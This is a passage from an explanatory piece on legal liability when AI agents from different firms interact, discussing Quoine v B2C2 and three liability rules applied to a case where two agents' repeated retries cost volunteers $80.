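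*Acting with AI* would let an informed user accept some risks, for example by switching off confirmation for small purchases, without excusing the developer for every result. This is better than enforcing a blanket disclaimer, but a company could ask for so many specific permissions that users would agree without reading them.

Passing on a cost can be fair. If the developer of scaffold A raised its price to cover what it owed the volunteers, operators would at least know what they were paying. If a hidden clause made each operator liable for an outage, they wouldn't know what they might owe.

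### When different firms' agents meet

In the 2020 Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2*, two firms' software together caused a loss. Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, had failed to update some security credentials, so its system couldn't get outside market prices. A program owned by B2C2, a trading firm, then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The court held that the trades were binding because the programmer of B2C2's software hadn't known about any mistake. One judge disagreed and would have asked whether a reasonable trader would have recognised an obvious error.

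The programs in that case followed fixed rules. With AI agents, the programmer's knowledge is a worse guide, since the programmer may never have considered anything like the transaction the agent made. The dissenting judge's test avoids this problem but makes it harder for firms to know in advance which deals courts will uphold.

Srinivasan offers lawmakers three options for losses that arise between firms' agents. The options can be compared using the volunteers' case, in which agents on scaffold A called another firm's trip planner, both kept retrying, and the repeated requests cost the volunteers an extra $80.

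Under joint and several liability, the volunteers could collect the $80 from either firm. Under proportional fault, each firm would owe $40 if they were equally careless. The third option is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. The developer of scaffold A would then owe most or all of the $80 unless it showed that the planner's maker was more at fault, perhaps because the volunteers had already warned that firm.

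The presumption gives victims an obvious first defendant and gives the coordinating developer a reason to check which agents its own agents use. The developer could limit repeated attempts or allow only approved partners. But developers might approve only large, well-known firms, and the rule would be harsh on a hobbyist whose scaffold coordinated agents from several wealthy companies.

It also needs a coordinator. Two trading agents that deal as equals don't have one, and neither do the 50,000 timetable agents, which never hand work to one another and whose only point of contact is the volunteers' server. According to Srinivasan, the EU AI Act has a similar gap, because when an agent calls another provider's tool, responsibility spreads among several companies, none of which can see the whole chain.

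For harms between equals, a duty on each firm to limit its own agents is more practical than a rule about who was in charge, because no firm needs to know how another's software works. If scaffold A and the trip planner each stopped after two attempts instead of three, one question would lead to four requests instead of nine.
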